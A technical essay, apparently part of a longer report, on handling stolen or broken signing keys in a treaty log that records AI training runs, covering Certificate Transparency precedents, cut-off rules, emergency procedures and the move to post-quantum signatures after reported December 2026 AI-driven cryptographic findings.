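Google does not trust the log before the cut-off either. In a thread started by Gable (2023), *"at least one SCT from non-Retired log" requirement*, DeBlasio explained that Google assumes nothing about a retired log's earlier integrity, partly because the exact time of a theft may be unknown. Someone suggested a separate "compromised" state so that certificates could keep relying on logs retired for harmless reasons. Palmer asked what the rules for each state would be, but nobody in the thread answered.

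The second promise gives only partial protection. In *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, Ayer described an attack that uses a stolen key together with a healthy log that is about to close. The attacker submits a false certificate minutes before that log shuts down and gets a genuine promise, but the log goes offline before anyone can read the entry. The attacker then uses the stolen key to forge a second promise from the retired log. Until browsers retire the closed log too, they may accept a certificate that no monitor has seen.

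### A cut-off for treaty records

Most of Google's reasoning does not apply to a record that may prove a violation. A website's owner can replace a certificate that stops working, but nobody can obtain a new record of a training run that ended last year. A treaty may also have only one log, in which case a record would have no promise from a second log to rely on.

The parties may accept a violation that a thief invented if the cut-off is too late, or let a guilty state get rid of an inconvenient record if it is too early. Google had no comparable reason to worry about a late cut-off, because every certificate still needed backing from another log.

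There is a stronger case for treating accidental and deliberate key compromises alike than for treating them differently. The parties have to withdraw a suspect key in either case, and they should do so without waiting for an investigation. Intent matters later, when they decide whether somebody broke the treaty.

Dated cosignatures allow a rule that Google could not use. An entry stands if, before the cut-off, a quorum cosigned a checkpoint that covers it, and any later entry needs fresh proof. The parties can then choose an early cut-off, because it leaves all the older records intact. Similarly, when Sigstore withdraws a key, it can state the time of the compromise, and users can still verify signatures from before that time.

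If CT2 had been a treaty log with hourly checkpoints, the last checkpoint before the break-in would have been at 01:00 on 3 May, and the cut-off would have been just after it. Entries that first appeared in the 23 checkpoints from 02:00 that day to midnight would have needed fresh proof.

For most entries, fresh proof could be simple. The custodian checks them against its own files and confirms them, and a checkpoint signed with a new key then covers them. If the custodian disputes an entry, the parties need other evidence, such as a copy in a second log, a signature made by the device that sent the record, or the original data behind the hash. The device's signature is probably the most useful, since someone who stole the log key would not have the device's key.

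A weakness may have existed long before anyone is known to have exploited it. O'Brien mentioned that distrust of CT2 could have been dated from months earlier, when DigiCert first installed the vulnerable software. A treaty should not backdate distrust that far without some sign of an intruder. Almost every system has flaws that are discovered later, so a state could otherwise cast doubt on a year of records by pointing to an old software bug.

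The rule also requires that witness keys haven't been stolen, because a thief can put an old date on a new cosignature. If only witnesses 1, 2 and 3 cosigned a checkpoint and somebody later steals witness 3's key, the checkpoint has just two reliable cosignatures. Later checkpoints cover the same records, so the parties can usually rely on one of those, but they will know less precisely when a record entered the log. The custodian should try to collect all five cosignatures every hour, so that a checkpoint still has a quorum if two witness keys are stolen.

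Witnesses' clocks can be wrong even when their keys are safe. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) requires anyone who requests a timestamp to check the reply at once, either against a trusted clock or by confirming that it contains a random number from the request. A custodian that checked cosignatures the same way would discover a faulty clock the same day rather than during a dispute ten years later.

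### Forward-secure signatures

Another approach is to limit what a stolen key can sign. In a forward-secure scheme, the owner replaces the private key at regular intervals and erases the old one, while the public key stays the same. Someone who steals the current private key cannot use it to forge signatures from earlier periods. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) credits Anderson with the idea and Bellare and Miner with its formal definition.

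The scheme in Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. The owner squares each period's key, divides by N and keeps the remainder as the next key. With a toy value of N = 1081 and a first key of 50, the sequence is:

```
period 1    50
period 2    50²  = 2500      remainder 338
period 3    338² = 114244    remainder 739
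period 4    739² = 546121    remainder 216
public key  216² = 46656     remainder 173
```

A signature from period 3 proves that the signer knew a number that becomes 173 after two squarings, without revealing the number. Someone who steals 739 in period 3 can easily compute 216 and sign for period 4. To sign for period 2, they would need to work backwards from 739 to a square root modulo N. That is easy for 1081, but for an N of 600 digits it is as hard as finding the two primes. (The real scheme runs several such sequences side by side.)

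A custodian could get much the same protection with ordinary keys. At the start of a three-year signing period, it would generate about 1,100 key pairs, one for each day, put the public keys in a Merkle tree and publish the root in the key list. Each evening it would erase that day's private key. A thief who broke in on day 500 would get the keys for that day and the remaining 600 or so, but none of the earlier ones. With ML-DSA-44, each signature would grow from about 2.4 KB to about 4.1 KB, because it would also include the day's public key and a proof that the key belongs to the tree.

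Witnesses would benefit most from changing keys daily, because the treaty relies on their dates. If they did so as well as the log, a thief with the log key and three witness keys could no longer forge 18 months of history. The thief could forge history only from the start of the day on which the last of the four keys was stolen.

A cut-off is still needed with forward security, because a thief can sign for the current day and every later one. Forward security also works only if the owner erases the old keys. A forgotten backup of the first key would let a thief sign for the whole three years, and a dishonest custodian could keep such a copy on purpose. Outsiders cannot verify that no copy exists. Forward security therefore protects an honest owner against a thief much better than it protects other states against the owner. Bellare and Miner's scheme would fail against a large quantum computer,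 which could factor N, but the version with daily keys works with any signature algorithm, including quantum-resistant ones.

### Claiming theft to disown a record

A signer may have a reason to leak their own key. Merkle's (1979) thesis on public-key cryptography discusses an objection from other researchers that a signer could publish their private key and then disown everything they had ever signed, since anyone could have used the key. Merkle proposed a witness who attests only to the time. If the signer says that a thief took the key yesterday, a message that the witness dated two months ago is still valid.

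Merkle saw that a signer could disown a message by falsely reporting a stolen key. Someone who signs a message at 2:00 can say that the key was stolen at 1:00 and that they did not notice until 3:00.

Suppose that in year 14 of the treaty, the log contains a record, dated 02:00 on a Tuesday, of a training run above the permitted size. Inspectors ask about it nine days later. The state that controls the custodian replies that somebody stole the log key on Monday and inserted the record. The witnesses' dates show that the record existed before the inspectors asked about it, but they do not rule out a theft on Monday.

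The custodian's behaviour is better evidence. In those nine days it has signed 216 more checkpoints, and all of them cover the disputed record. If a thief had used a copied key to add the record, the witnesses would have refused the custodian's next checkpoint, at 03:00. The state's story can be true only if the intruder broke into the custodian's systems and added the record to its database before the custodian signed. This is possible, since CT2's intruder could run commands on the log's servers. But inspectors can investigate such a claim by examining the servers and checking whether the data centre's recording device sent the record.

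A deadline that shifts the burden of proof would narrow the gap further. The treaty could give the custodian seven days to dispute an entry by showing signs of a break-in, and the parties would then look for independent evidence. After seven days, the entry would stand unless the custodian itself produced strong evidence against it. Barring late disputes altogether would be unfair, because careful intruders can stay hidden for months. To meet the deadline, the custodian would need to compare each day's new entries with the number of records that the data centres' devices sent.

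Claiming a theft should also have consequences, but badly designed ones could do more harm than false claims. A custodian that expects punishment for reporting a suspected theft may say nothing and hope that the thief never uses the key. A similar concern arose in the CT2 discussion when Palmer asked which other systems the same staff and managers had worked on. Sleevi objected that people would stop being open if they feared blame for mistakes. A treaty should encourage reports like DigiCert's, which came within a day even though DigiCert could not confirm the theft.

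The treaty could therefore require less of a custodian that reports a theft than of a state that disowns a record. A custodian that reports a theft would have to replace its key and confirm the recent entries. A state that disputes a cosigned record would also have to open the signing device and servers to inspectors from the rival bloc, produce the original data for the disputed period and accept an extra inspection of the data centre. An innocent state would want much of this evidence examined anyway, but a guilty one might refuse. If the state refused, the record would stand.

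Merkle expected repeated disavowals to arouse suspicion. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, as guessed earlier, the chance of two or more thefts of the log key in thirty years is about 4 per cent, and the chance of three or more is about 0.4 per cent. A third claim of theft would therefore be hard to believe, unless the custodian had left the same weakness in place.

The timing of a theft is less useful as evidence, because a rival that stole a state's key to frame it would make the theft coincide with a damaging record. A genuine theft would fall in the same week as a particular record by chance only about once in 5,000 times, so such a match can suggest that the state is lying about the theft, but it is also consistent with a frame-up.

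*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, addresses this problem. It describes a way to combine several authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging data would require all the parties to collude, and no party acting alone could reduce the others' confidence in the data.

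The treaty log comes close to that standard for old entries, because a custodian that publishes its own key cannot undo the cosignatures. It still falls short, because four stolen keys out of six are enough for a complete forgery. Requiring at least one cosignature from each bloc would help, because each side could then rely on its own witnesses. But it would also let either bloc stop the log by withholding its cosignatures.

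A bloc could also publish both of its witnesses' keys and claim they were stolen. Checkpoints with five cosignatures would still have three reliable ones, but those with only four would fall below the quorum. The parties would then have to rely on a later, complete checkpoint that covers the same records.

### Alleging theft to discredit a rival

A state could also easily claim that someone has stolen a rival's key, and the claim would be hard to refute. DigiCert, for example, could not prove that nobody had copied its key, even after examining its own servers.

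The treaty can provide for a demonstration in which the other parties choose a random text and the accuser produces a signature on it that verifies under the allegedly stolen key. This would prove that somebody other than the custodian can use the key. An accuser may be unwilling because it would have to explain how it got the signature, though it could say that an anonymous source supplied it. Without a demonstration or other evidence of a break-in, the accusation should lead at most to an inspection of the signing device and an early key change, and should not affect existing records. The treaty should limit how often a state can demand an inspection in this way, or a rival could use the demands to disrupt the log.

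A rival that really has the key could do more damage by signing a checkpoint that conflicts with the custodian's. Under the automatic rule suggested for faulty logs, any party could then make the log read-only by producing the two checkpoints. The rule therefore needs an exception for cases where one of the checkpoints lacks a quorum of cosignatures. A thief could have signed that checkpoint as easily as the custodian, so the log should be allowed to continue under a new key. If both checkpoints have a quorum, at least one witness has cheated or lost its key too, and the log should stay closed while the parties investigate.

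### The first hour, day and month

The parties should agree on an emergency procedure before they need it and rehearse it during planned rotations. The procedure below assumes that one log key or witness key may have been stolen and that the signature algorithm is still secure.

In the first hour, the custodian and witnesses stop any further forgeries and save the evidence.

1. Whoever suspects the theft tells the custodian, all five witnesses and the holders of the list keys, without waiting for proof.
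2. The owner stops using the suspect key, except to sign a notice withdrawing it. (A thief could sign the same notice, but then the key would deserve to be withdrawn.) If a custodian does not respond, two of the five holders of the list keys can suspend the log.
3. Each witness publishes the size, root and date of the last checkpoint it cosigned. If the custodian does not recognise one of them, somebody else has probably used its key.
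4. Staff disconnect the affected machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain traces of the intruder.
5. Data centres keep their new records in local storage until the log resumes.
6. Engineers check for an innocent cause. In March 2023, the certificate authority Sectigo moved its Sabre log to new software and accidentally gave it the key of a test log called Dodo. According to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023), Sabre's signatures were wrong for 20 hours before anyone corrected the mistake. In a treaty log, rivals might well take such signatures for the work of a thief.

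On the first day, the log resumes and the parties agree on a provisional cut-off.

1. The custodian starts signing with its standby key, or with the next key whose hash is already in the key list, on a different machine that inspectors have checked. The first new checkpoint must extend the last genuine one.
2. The parties announce a provisional cut-off at the last fully cosigned checkpoint before the first sign of intrusion. They give the time in UTC, which would have prevented the confusion over CT2.
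3. The holders of the list keys issue a new key list that marks the key as withdrawn and includes the cut-off. Embassies carry copies to inspectors whose devices are offline. A device that cannot get the new list should refuse new checkpoints. Google Chrome does the opposite and stops enforcing its log rules after 70 days without an updated list, which is reasonable for a browser but would reward anyone who withheld a treaty list.
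4. Every party searches its stored checkpoints for signatures that the custodian does not recognise.

During the first month, the parties decide which records stand.

1. Within seven days, the custodian confirms or disputes every entry made after the provisional cut-off.
2. Inspectors from both blocs examine the affected machine, along with any other log or witness machine that uses the same software or has the same administrators. This was the useful part of Palmer's question.
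3. A panel with members from both blocs considers the disputed entries and rules on each of them by the thirtieth day. Where the evidence is inconclusive, it marks the entry as unproven and orders an inspection of the data centre concerned.
4. The holders of the list keys set the final cut-off by four signatures out of five. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, a Sandia report on monitoring the nuclear test ban, similarly advises distributing trust in key management among several parties. They may move the cut-off earlier if the inspectors find older traces of the intruder, or later if they find that the key was safe for longer than anyone thought.
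5. The custodian destroys its remaining copies of the private key in front of representatives of both blocs, once the inspectors no longer need them. The public key stays on the list with its cut-off.

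## Moving to post-quantum signatures

The emergency procedure for a stolen key works only because the other keys are still secure. If the signature algorithm is broken, all six keys can become insecure on the same day. A forger can work from the public keys, which anyone can read in the key list, without breaking into anything. Rotation does not help, because signatures from new keys of the same kind would be just as easy to forge.

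The forger could write a complete false history, give it a full quorum and choose the dates. transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* points out that a forger could also make an honest log look dishonest by signing a false root in its name, and that nobody could tell the forged checkpoint from a genuine one. Under the rule suggested earlier, the log closes while the parties investigate if two conflicting checkpoints both have a quorum, so a forger could close it at will.

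To protect the log against a large quantum computer, the parties would need new signatures but could keep the same hash tree. Such a computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from its public key, but it would still need about 2^128 steps to find another input with a given SHA-256 hash, which is far too many to be feasible.

### The December 2026 disclosures

Until recently, the main reason to switch was that somebody might one day build a quantum computer able to break current signatures. A more pressing reason emerged on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) said in a press release that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agency advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum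 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the press release at length.

The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement, which said that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

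Anthropic and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics rather than in faulty software, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

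None of these statements names an affected algorithm. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and the agencies have not said how much security the algorithms have lost or what resources an attack would require. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that NIST did not say whether the problem involves quantum computers, and that when NIST expressed confidence, it seems to have been referring to other research that Anthropic had already published.

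### Which algorithms might be affected

The most detailed public guess comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which include P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

The argument relies on the NSA's list of algorithms that organisations should look for, which includes EdDSA, the family to which Ed25519 belongs, and every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. For organisations that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures in their root keys, the NSA recommends RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody has mentioned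 such an advance.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, doubts that the list reveals so much. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) notes that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would probably have appeared without any new attack. Hurst attributes the urgency to AI getting better at mathematics and governments knowing how slowly they replace equipment.

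The NSA's advice surprised Bruce Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are fairly new. Schneier (2026) argues in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that less-studied algorithms should be more vulnerable to AI. He nevertheless took the NSA's list to imply a break in elliptic curves. According to Soghoian, Schneier later added that a reliable source had described P-256 as broken, but cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised security, even an impractical one. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

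Hurst is right that the list alone is weak evidence. But a treaty body would not need to settle the question before acting, because many logs and witnesses depend on the suspect curves. Almost all Certificate Transparency logs sign with P-256, and Ed25519 was the first algorithm that the C2SP project specified for witnesses.

The official reassurance also means less for a treaty than for a website. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" might describe an attack that only a few rich organisations can afford. A treaty's adversaries are states, which can afford it, and they would need to break only four keys to forge a complete false history. One government also now knows of weaknesses that others have not seen. If a treaty log were signing with P-256 today, the other parties would have good reason to wonder whether that government could forge it.

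### What the lattice papers prove

Anthropic published a collection of papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, two days before the NSA's advisory. Like many people, Otto (2026) connected the two in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, but the companies said in a statement on 5 December that the events were unrelated.

ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of solving equations that are slightly wrong. In this toy example, all arithmetic is modulo 97, and each right-hand side is off by one:

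```
35·s1 + 62·s2  ≈  36
18·s1 + 77·s2  ≈  15
54·s1 + 29·s2  ≈  41
```

The secret is s1 = 2, s2 = 1. If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them with school algebra. The errors make that method fail, but with only two unknowns it is still easy to try every pair of small numbers. ML-DSA-44 has 1,024 unknowns, each between −2 and 2, and 1,024 equations modulo 8,380,417. The public key consists of the coefficients and the right-hand sides, and a signature proves that the signer knows the small solution without revealing it.

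A full table of coefficients would have about a million entries. To save space, ML-DSA divides it into 16 square blocks, each 256 numbers wide, and fills each block by repeatedly shifting a single row and changing some signs. Lattices with this pattern are called structured. The best practical attacks don't use the pattern, but the new papers prove that a quantum computer can exploit it.

For a fixed number of blocks of width n, the new algorithm takes about n^(c·log n) steps, where c is a constant. This growth is called quasi-polynomial, and it is far slower than the exponential growth of earlier attacks. The next table shows why the algorithm does not threaten ML-DSA today. It uses two formulas invented for illustration, 2^(n/2) steps for the older attack and n^(16·log₂ n) for the new one.

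| Block width n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |

The new attack does better only in the last row, and every version of ML-DSA uses blocks of width 256. The stronger versions use more blocks rather than wider ones. The 44 in ML-DSA-44 stands for four rows of four blocks, and ML-DSA-87 has eight rows of seven. A group of cryptographers who saw the papers two weeks early estimated that the computation actually required is in the same range as the first row or higher. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-DSA-44.

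Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry is more likely to cause harm. Valsorda finds the papers reassuring because they suggest that the AI companies have been attacking ML-DSA and that these results are the best they have found. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers.

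The outlook over thirty years is less certain. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improved attack will work against the sizes in use. Otto quotes Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. CIRG still recommends continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It advises adopters to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace.

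### A post-quantum cosignature

The C2SP specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines one format for Ed25519 and another for ML-DSA-44. With ML-DSA-44, witness 1 does not sign the text of the treaty log's checkpoint directly. It first builds this 94-byte message and signs that:

| Field | Bytes | Content for the treaty log |
|---|---|---|
| label | 12 | the fixed text "subtree/v1", a line break and a zero byte |
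| cosigner_name | 1 + 9 | length, then "witness-1" |
| timestamp | 8 | seconds since the start of 1970 |
| log_origin | 1 + 15 | length, then "ai-treaty-log-1" |
| start | 8 | 0 |
| end | 8 | 9,120,446, the number of records |
| hash | 32 | the root |

The label prevents anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as a cosignature. The start field exists because a witness can also sign part of a tree, beginning at a later record. It is always zero for a whole checkpoint.

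The witness sends back a line with its name, a four-byte key identifier, the timestamp again and the 2,420-byte signature. The identifier comes from a hash of the name, the public key and a number for the algorithm (6 for ML-DSA-44, 4 for Ed25519), so software can tell which algorithm to use before it checks the signature.

The specification allows a timestamp of zero, which means the witness makes no claim to have signed the largest tree it had seen. Since the rules for cut-offs and signing periods depend on dates, treaty verifiers should reject any checkpoint cosignature with a zero timestamp. ML-DSA cosignatures also do not cover any extra lines that a custodian adds below the root, so custodians should not put anything important there.

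The ML-DSA format improves on the older Ed25519 format by including the witness's name in the signed message. With Ed25519, an institution that runs two witnesses must give them different keys, because a signature alone does not show which witness made it.

TrustFabric, a team at Google, has implemented the new format in Tessera, its library for building logs. Tessera accepts either an Ed25519 or an ML-DSA key, and the team intends to eventually deprecate everything except ML-DSA. The team's staging witnesses, used for testing, already return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures, and some logs built with Tessera publish checkpoints with ML-DSA signatures from both the log and these witnesses. This is good evidence that the format works, but it does not yet show that independent institutions can run it for years.

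### Thirty years of larger signatures

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the figures for ML-DSA-44 in the table below, and NIST's standards FIPS 204 and FIPS 205 give those for ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA is built entirely from hash functions, and its "s" versions have smaller signatures but take longer to sign. The last column covers all six signatures on every hourly checkpoint, about 1.58 million in total.

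| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Thirty years of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 0.1 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3.8 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7.3 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 12.4 GB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 47 GB |

Even the data in the last row would fit on a cheap memory card, so the parties could choose a scheme for its security, with little regard for the size of its signatures.

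Web certificates are different because a server sends one each time a browser opens a connection. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the certificate authority's signature and two log promises would add 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44, compared with 192 bytes for three signatures of the smallest current kind. A website with a billion connections a day would send an extra 7 terabytes daily. A treaty receipt with a log signature, three cosignatures and an inclusion proof is larger, at about 10 KB, but few people will ask for one. An inspector who made the 3,200 random checks described earlier would download about 33 MB of receipts.

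The web's designers are responding by sending fewer signatures. Benjamin and colleagues propose a system in which a certificate authority logs its certificates and signs the log's root, so one signature covers a whole batch. Browsers can also receive selected roots in advance, in which case a website needs to send only an inclusion proof. Treaty inspectors could similarly carry a set of checked roots.

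Signatures on individual records would take up more space than those on checkpoints. If a device in the data centre signs every record with ML-DSA-44, and the log grows at the rate in the earlier examples, the signatures would take up about 56 GB over thirty years. That is still practical to store, but a log with a thousand times as many records would need a better design. Sigstore has the same problem with software signatures, and Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a new record format meant to avoid storing so much signature data.

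### Changing the algorithm

In the key list shown earlier, the custodian replaced an Ed25519 key with an ML-DSA-44 key overnight on 1 January of year 7. That is too abrupt for a change of algorithm, because verifiers need new software as well as a new key. A safer change would start in year 5.

1. In January of year 5, the parties make an inventory of every place where the system relies on a signature. Besides the log and witness keys, it should cover the list keys, the recording devices in data centres, the inspectors' devices, and the keys that manufacturers use to sign updates for all this equipment. The NSA advises its own users to do the same and to single out equipment that nobody can update.
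2. By July, every verifier has software that can check both algorithms. The holders of the list keys create ML-DSA list keys, and inspectors bring every device they can reach up to date. The list keys have to change early because anyone who can forge a key list can approve keys of their own.
3. From July, the custodian and witnesses sign every checkpoint with both algorithms. Software that does not know the new keys ignores the extra signatures, so this step breaks nothing and gives the operators six months to find faults.
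4. In January of year 6, the parties issue a key list that contains the new log and witness keys. The same list specifies that Ed25519 signatures will not count on checkpoints dated after 31 December.
5. From 1 January of year 7, verifiers refuse new checkpoints without ML-DSA signatures from the log and three witnesses. Witnesses also refuse to cosign a checkpoint that only the old log key has signed.

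Until step 5, the new signatures do not stop a forger. Suppose that in October of year 6 an attacker can forge Ed25519 signatures. The attacker writes a false checkpoint, adds forged Ed25519 signatures from the log and three witnesses, and leaves out the ML-DSA signatures. A verifier that accepts either algorithm will accept the checkpoint. This is a downgrade attack, in which the attacker gets a verifier to use the weakest method it still allows. Hurst makes the same point about root keys, where clients that trust the new root remain exposed for as long as they also trust the old one.

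Some party may want to delay step 5. A state that knows how to exploit the old algorithm benefits for as long as verifiers accept it, and a state with a warehouse of old devices may simply want more time. By putting the end date in the list that introduces the new keys, the parties avoid a second vote. (The end date does not protect old checkpoints, which need separate measures because a forger can also backdate.)

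The stored device from the earlier example missed the change and still holds version 3 of the key list. If that version's list keys used Ed25519, anyone who could forge Ed25519 signatures could make a false version 4 that the device would accept. The chain of lists would then no longer be a safe way to update the device, so an inspector would have to load the current list by hand and compare its hash with a copy from an embassy.

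Some equipment may also be unable to switch algorithms. Hurst suggests asking suppliers to demonstrate how they would replace the algorithm that a device uses to check its own software updates. If they would have to replace the circuit board, the buyer should find out before signing the contract. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses "crypto agility" to mean the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while those systems keep running. A treaty could require crypto agility in every device the parties buy.

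Two years may be optimistic. Hurst notes that the US government told its agencies to adopt DNSSEC by December 2009, and that nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. Official timetables for post-quantum signatures also keep changing. Otto reports that an executive order in 2026 brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. In October, NIST published its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every size after 2030, and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a federal milestone of 2031 for signatures. Soghoian writes that NIST promised a more aggressive schedule less than six weeks after publishing the plan.

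A treaty also needs a faster way to replace an algorithm that fails without warning. Pre-rotation can provide one if the reserve key behind each published hash uses a different algorithm. Verifiers would have received the hash while the old signatures were still secure, so they could check the reserve key against it without relying on a broken signature.

The parties would still have to agree that the algorithm had failed. They could test for this by deriving an Ed25519 public key from the hash of an agreed sentence, in a way that leaves nobody knowing the matching private key. A valid signature under that key would prove that somebody can forge Ed25519 signatures, and whoever produced it would not have to reveal the method. A state that wanted to exploit the weakness in secret would not publish such a signature, so the test could miss the failure.

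### Signing with two kinds of algorithm

After the migration, the log would again depend on one algorithm. The signers could instead keep using two, chosen so that a weakness discovered in one is unlikely to affect the other. How much protection the second signature adds would then depend on the rule that verifiers apply.

| Verifiers accept a checkpoint with | If somebody can forge one algorithm | If one algorithm's software stops working |
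|---|---|---|
| either signature | the forger succeeds | the log continues |
| both signatures | the forger fails | the log stops |

Only the second rule improves security. A verifier should apply it to each witness, counting the witness only if both of its signatures are valid.

Recent experience supports having two signature schemes. NIST was considering HAWK, a lattice-based scheme, as a future standard until AI helped to find a serious weakness in it. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how one researcher and the company's Claude model developed the attack in a week. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme in July 2026. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack did no harm, but it shows how quickly an apparently sound scheme can fail.

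Software is another source of risk. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the reference software for ML-KEM, a lattice-based scheme for exchanging encryption keys, has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks. In a timing attack, someone learns about a secret by measuring how long a computer takes to process it. The blog's author has also written about bugs in ML-DSA. A flaw of this kind in the witnesses' software could expose several keys at once, even if nobody solved the underlying mathematical problem.

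The main argument against using two algorithms is that they complicate the system. The signers would have twelve keys to rotate instead of six, and under the stricter rule a fault in either algorithm's software could stop the log. The NSA used to oppose combining old and new algorithms, apparently for simplicity. In December it accepted a combination for key exchange, which Valsorda takes as a sign of how urgently it wants people to move.

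Signing with two schemes is probably worth the extra work for a treaty log, which has only six signers and one checkpoint an hour. SLH-DSA is the best scheme to pair with ML-DSA. Forging an SLH-DSA signature would require breaking its hash function, and the log's tree already depends on a hash function, so the parties would not have to trust a new kind of mathematics. Signatures from both schemes would take up about 16 GB over thirty years. Ed25519 would add less overhead and would protect against mistakes in new ML-DSA software, but only while nobody could forge Ed25519 signatures, and how long that will last is now in doubt.

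The parties could even use SLH-DSA alone, which would be simpler. However, the C2SP specification has no format for SLH-DSA cosignatures, so they would have to write one, and a bug in a single piece of software could again affect every signer. If they use both schemes, each signer should keep the two keys in different devices so that a thief who breaks into one doesn't get both keys.

### Keys that must never sign twice

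NIST has also approved two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS. They have smaller signatures than SLH-DSA but are much easier to misuse, because each private key is a collection of one-time keys, each of which can safely sign only one message.

In a toy version for three-bit messages, the signer prepares two secrets for each bit and publishes the hashes of all six.

```
             bit 1   bit 2   bit 3
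if it is 0     a0      b0      c0
if it is 1     a1      b1      c1
```

To sign 011, the signer reveals a0, b1 and c1, and anyone can hash them and compare the results with the published hashes. If the signer later signs 110 with the same secrets, the second signature reveals a1, b1 and c0. A forger then has both secrets for the first and third bits, and can sign 010 or 111, which the signer never approved. Real messages are longer, and LMS and XMSS use a more compact method, but a repeated key can make forgery feasible there too.

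Both schemes put many one-time keys in a Merkle tree and publish its root as the public key. A tree with 32,768 one-time keys would be enough for the 26,300 hourly checkpoints in a three-year signing period, and an LMS signature from such a tree can be as small as 1.6 KB. The schemes are called stateful because the signer must keep a counter of which keys it has used.

The counter is a serious weakness in a system that needs backups. Venafi's Certificate Transparency log once restarted from an old backup and signed a second, shorter history. If it had used LMS and the backup had included the key and its counter, the counter would have gone back too, and the next signature would have reused a one-time key. Copying each new log key to a second device, as advised earlier, would also be dangerous, since both copies could use the same one-time key. NIST's rules for these schemes forbid taking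 the private key out of the hardware that created it, so a custodian would need to give its standby device a separate tree and list both public keys.

A custodian could also reuse a one-time key deliberately. To disown a record, it could sign two different checkpoints with the same key and then claim that a forger had combined the two signatures. The treaty should count any such reuse as a fault that closes the log. Reuse would be easy to prove because each signature contains the number of its one-time key.

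SLH-DSA avoids the counter by choosing from a vast number of keys in a way that looks random. Two signatures will rarely use the same key, and each key can safely sign a few messages. A treaty log can easily handle the larger signatures, so it has little reason to accept the risk of a counter. LMS or XMSS might still suit manufacturers' software updates, where a signer makes only a few signatures a year and can record each one by hand.

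### States that prefer their own algorithms

The drafters of a treaty between rivals cannot assume that every party will accept NIST's standards. The NSA advises on those standards, and Soghoian observes that many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor. Other governments are unlikely to trust it more. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies reported, a question outsiders cannot answer.

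China has its own approved algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited researchers around the world to propose a new generation, including algorithms that resist quantum computers. South Korea has run its own competition, and Russia has national standards too. SM2 and one version of Russia's signature standard use 256-bit elliptic curves, so they would be affected as well if Valsorda is right and the attack works on such curves in general.

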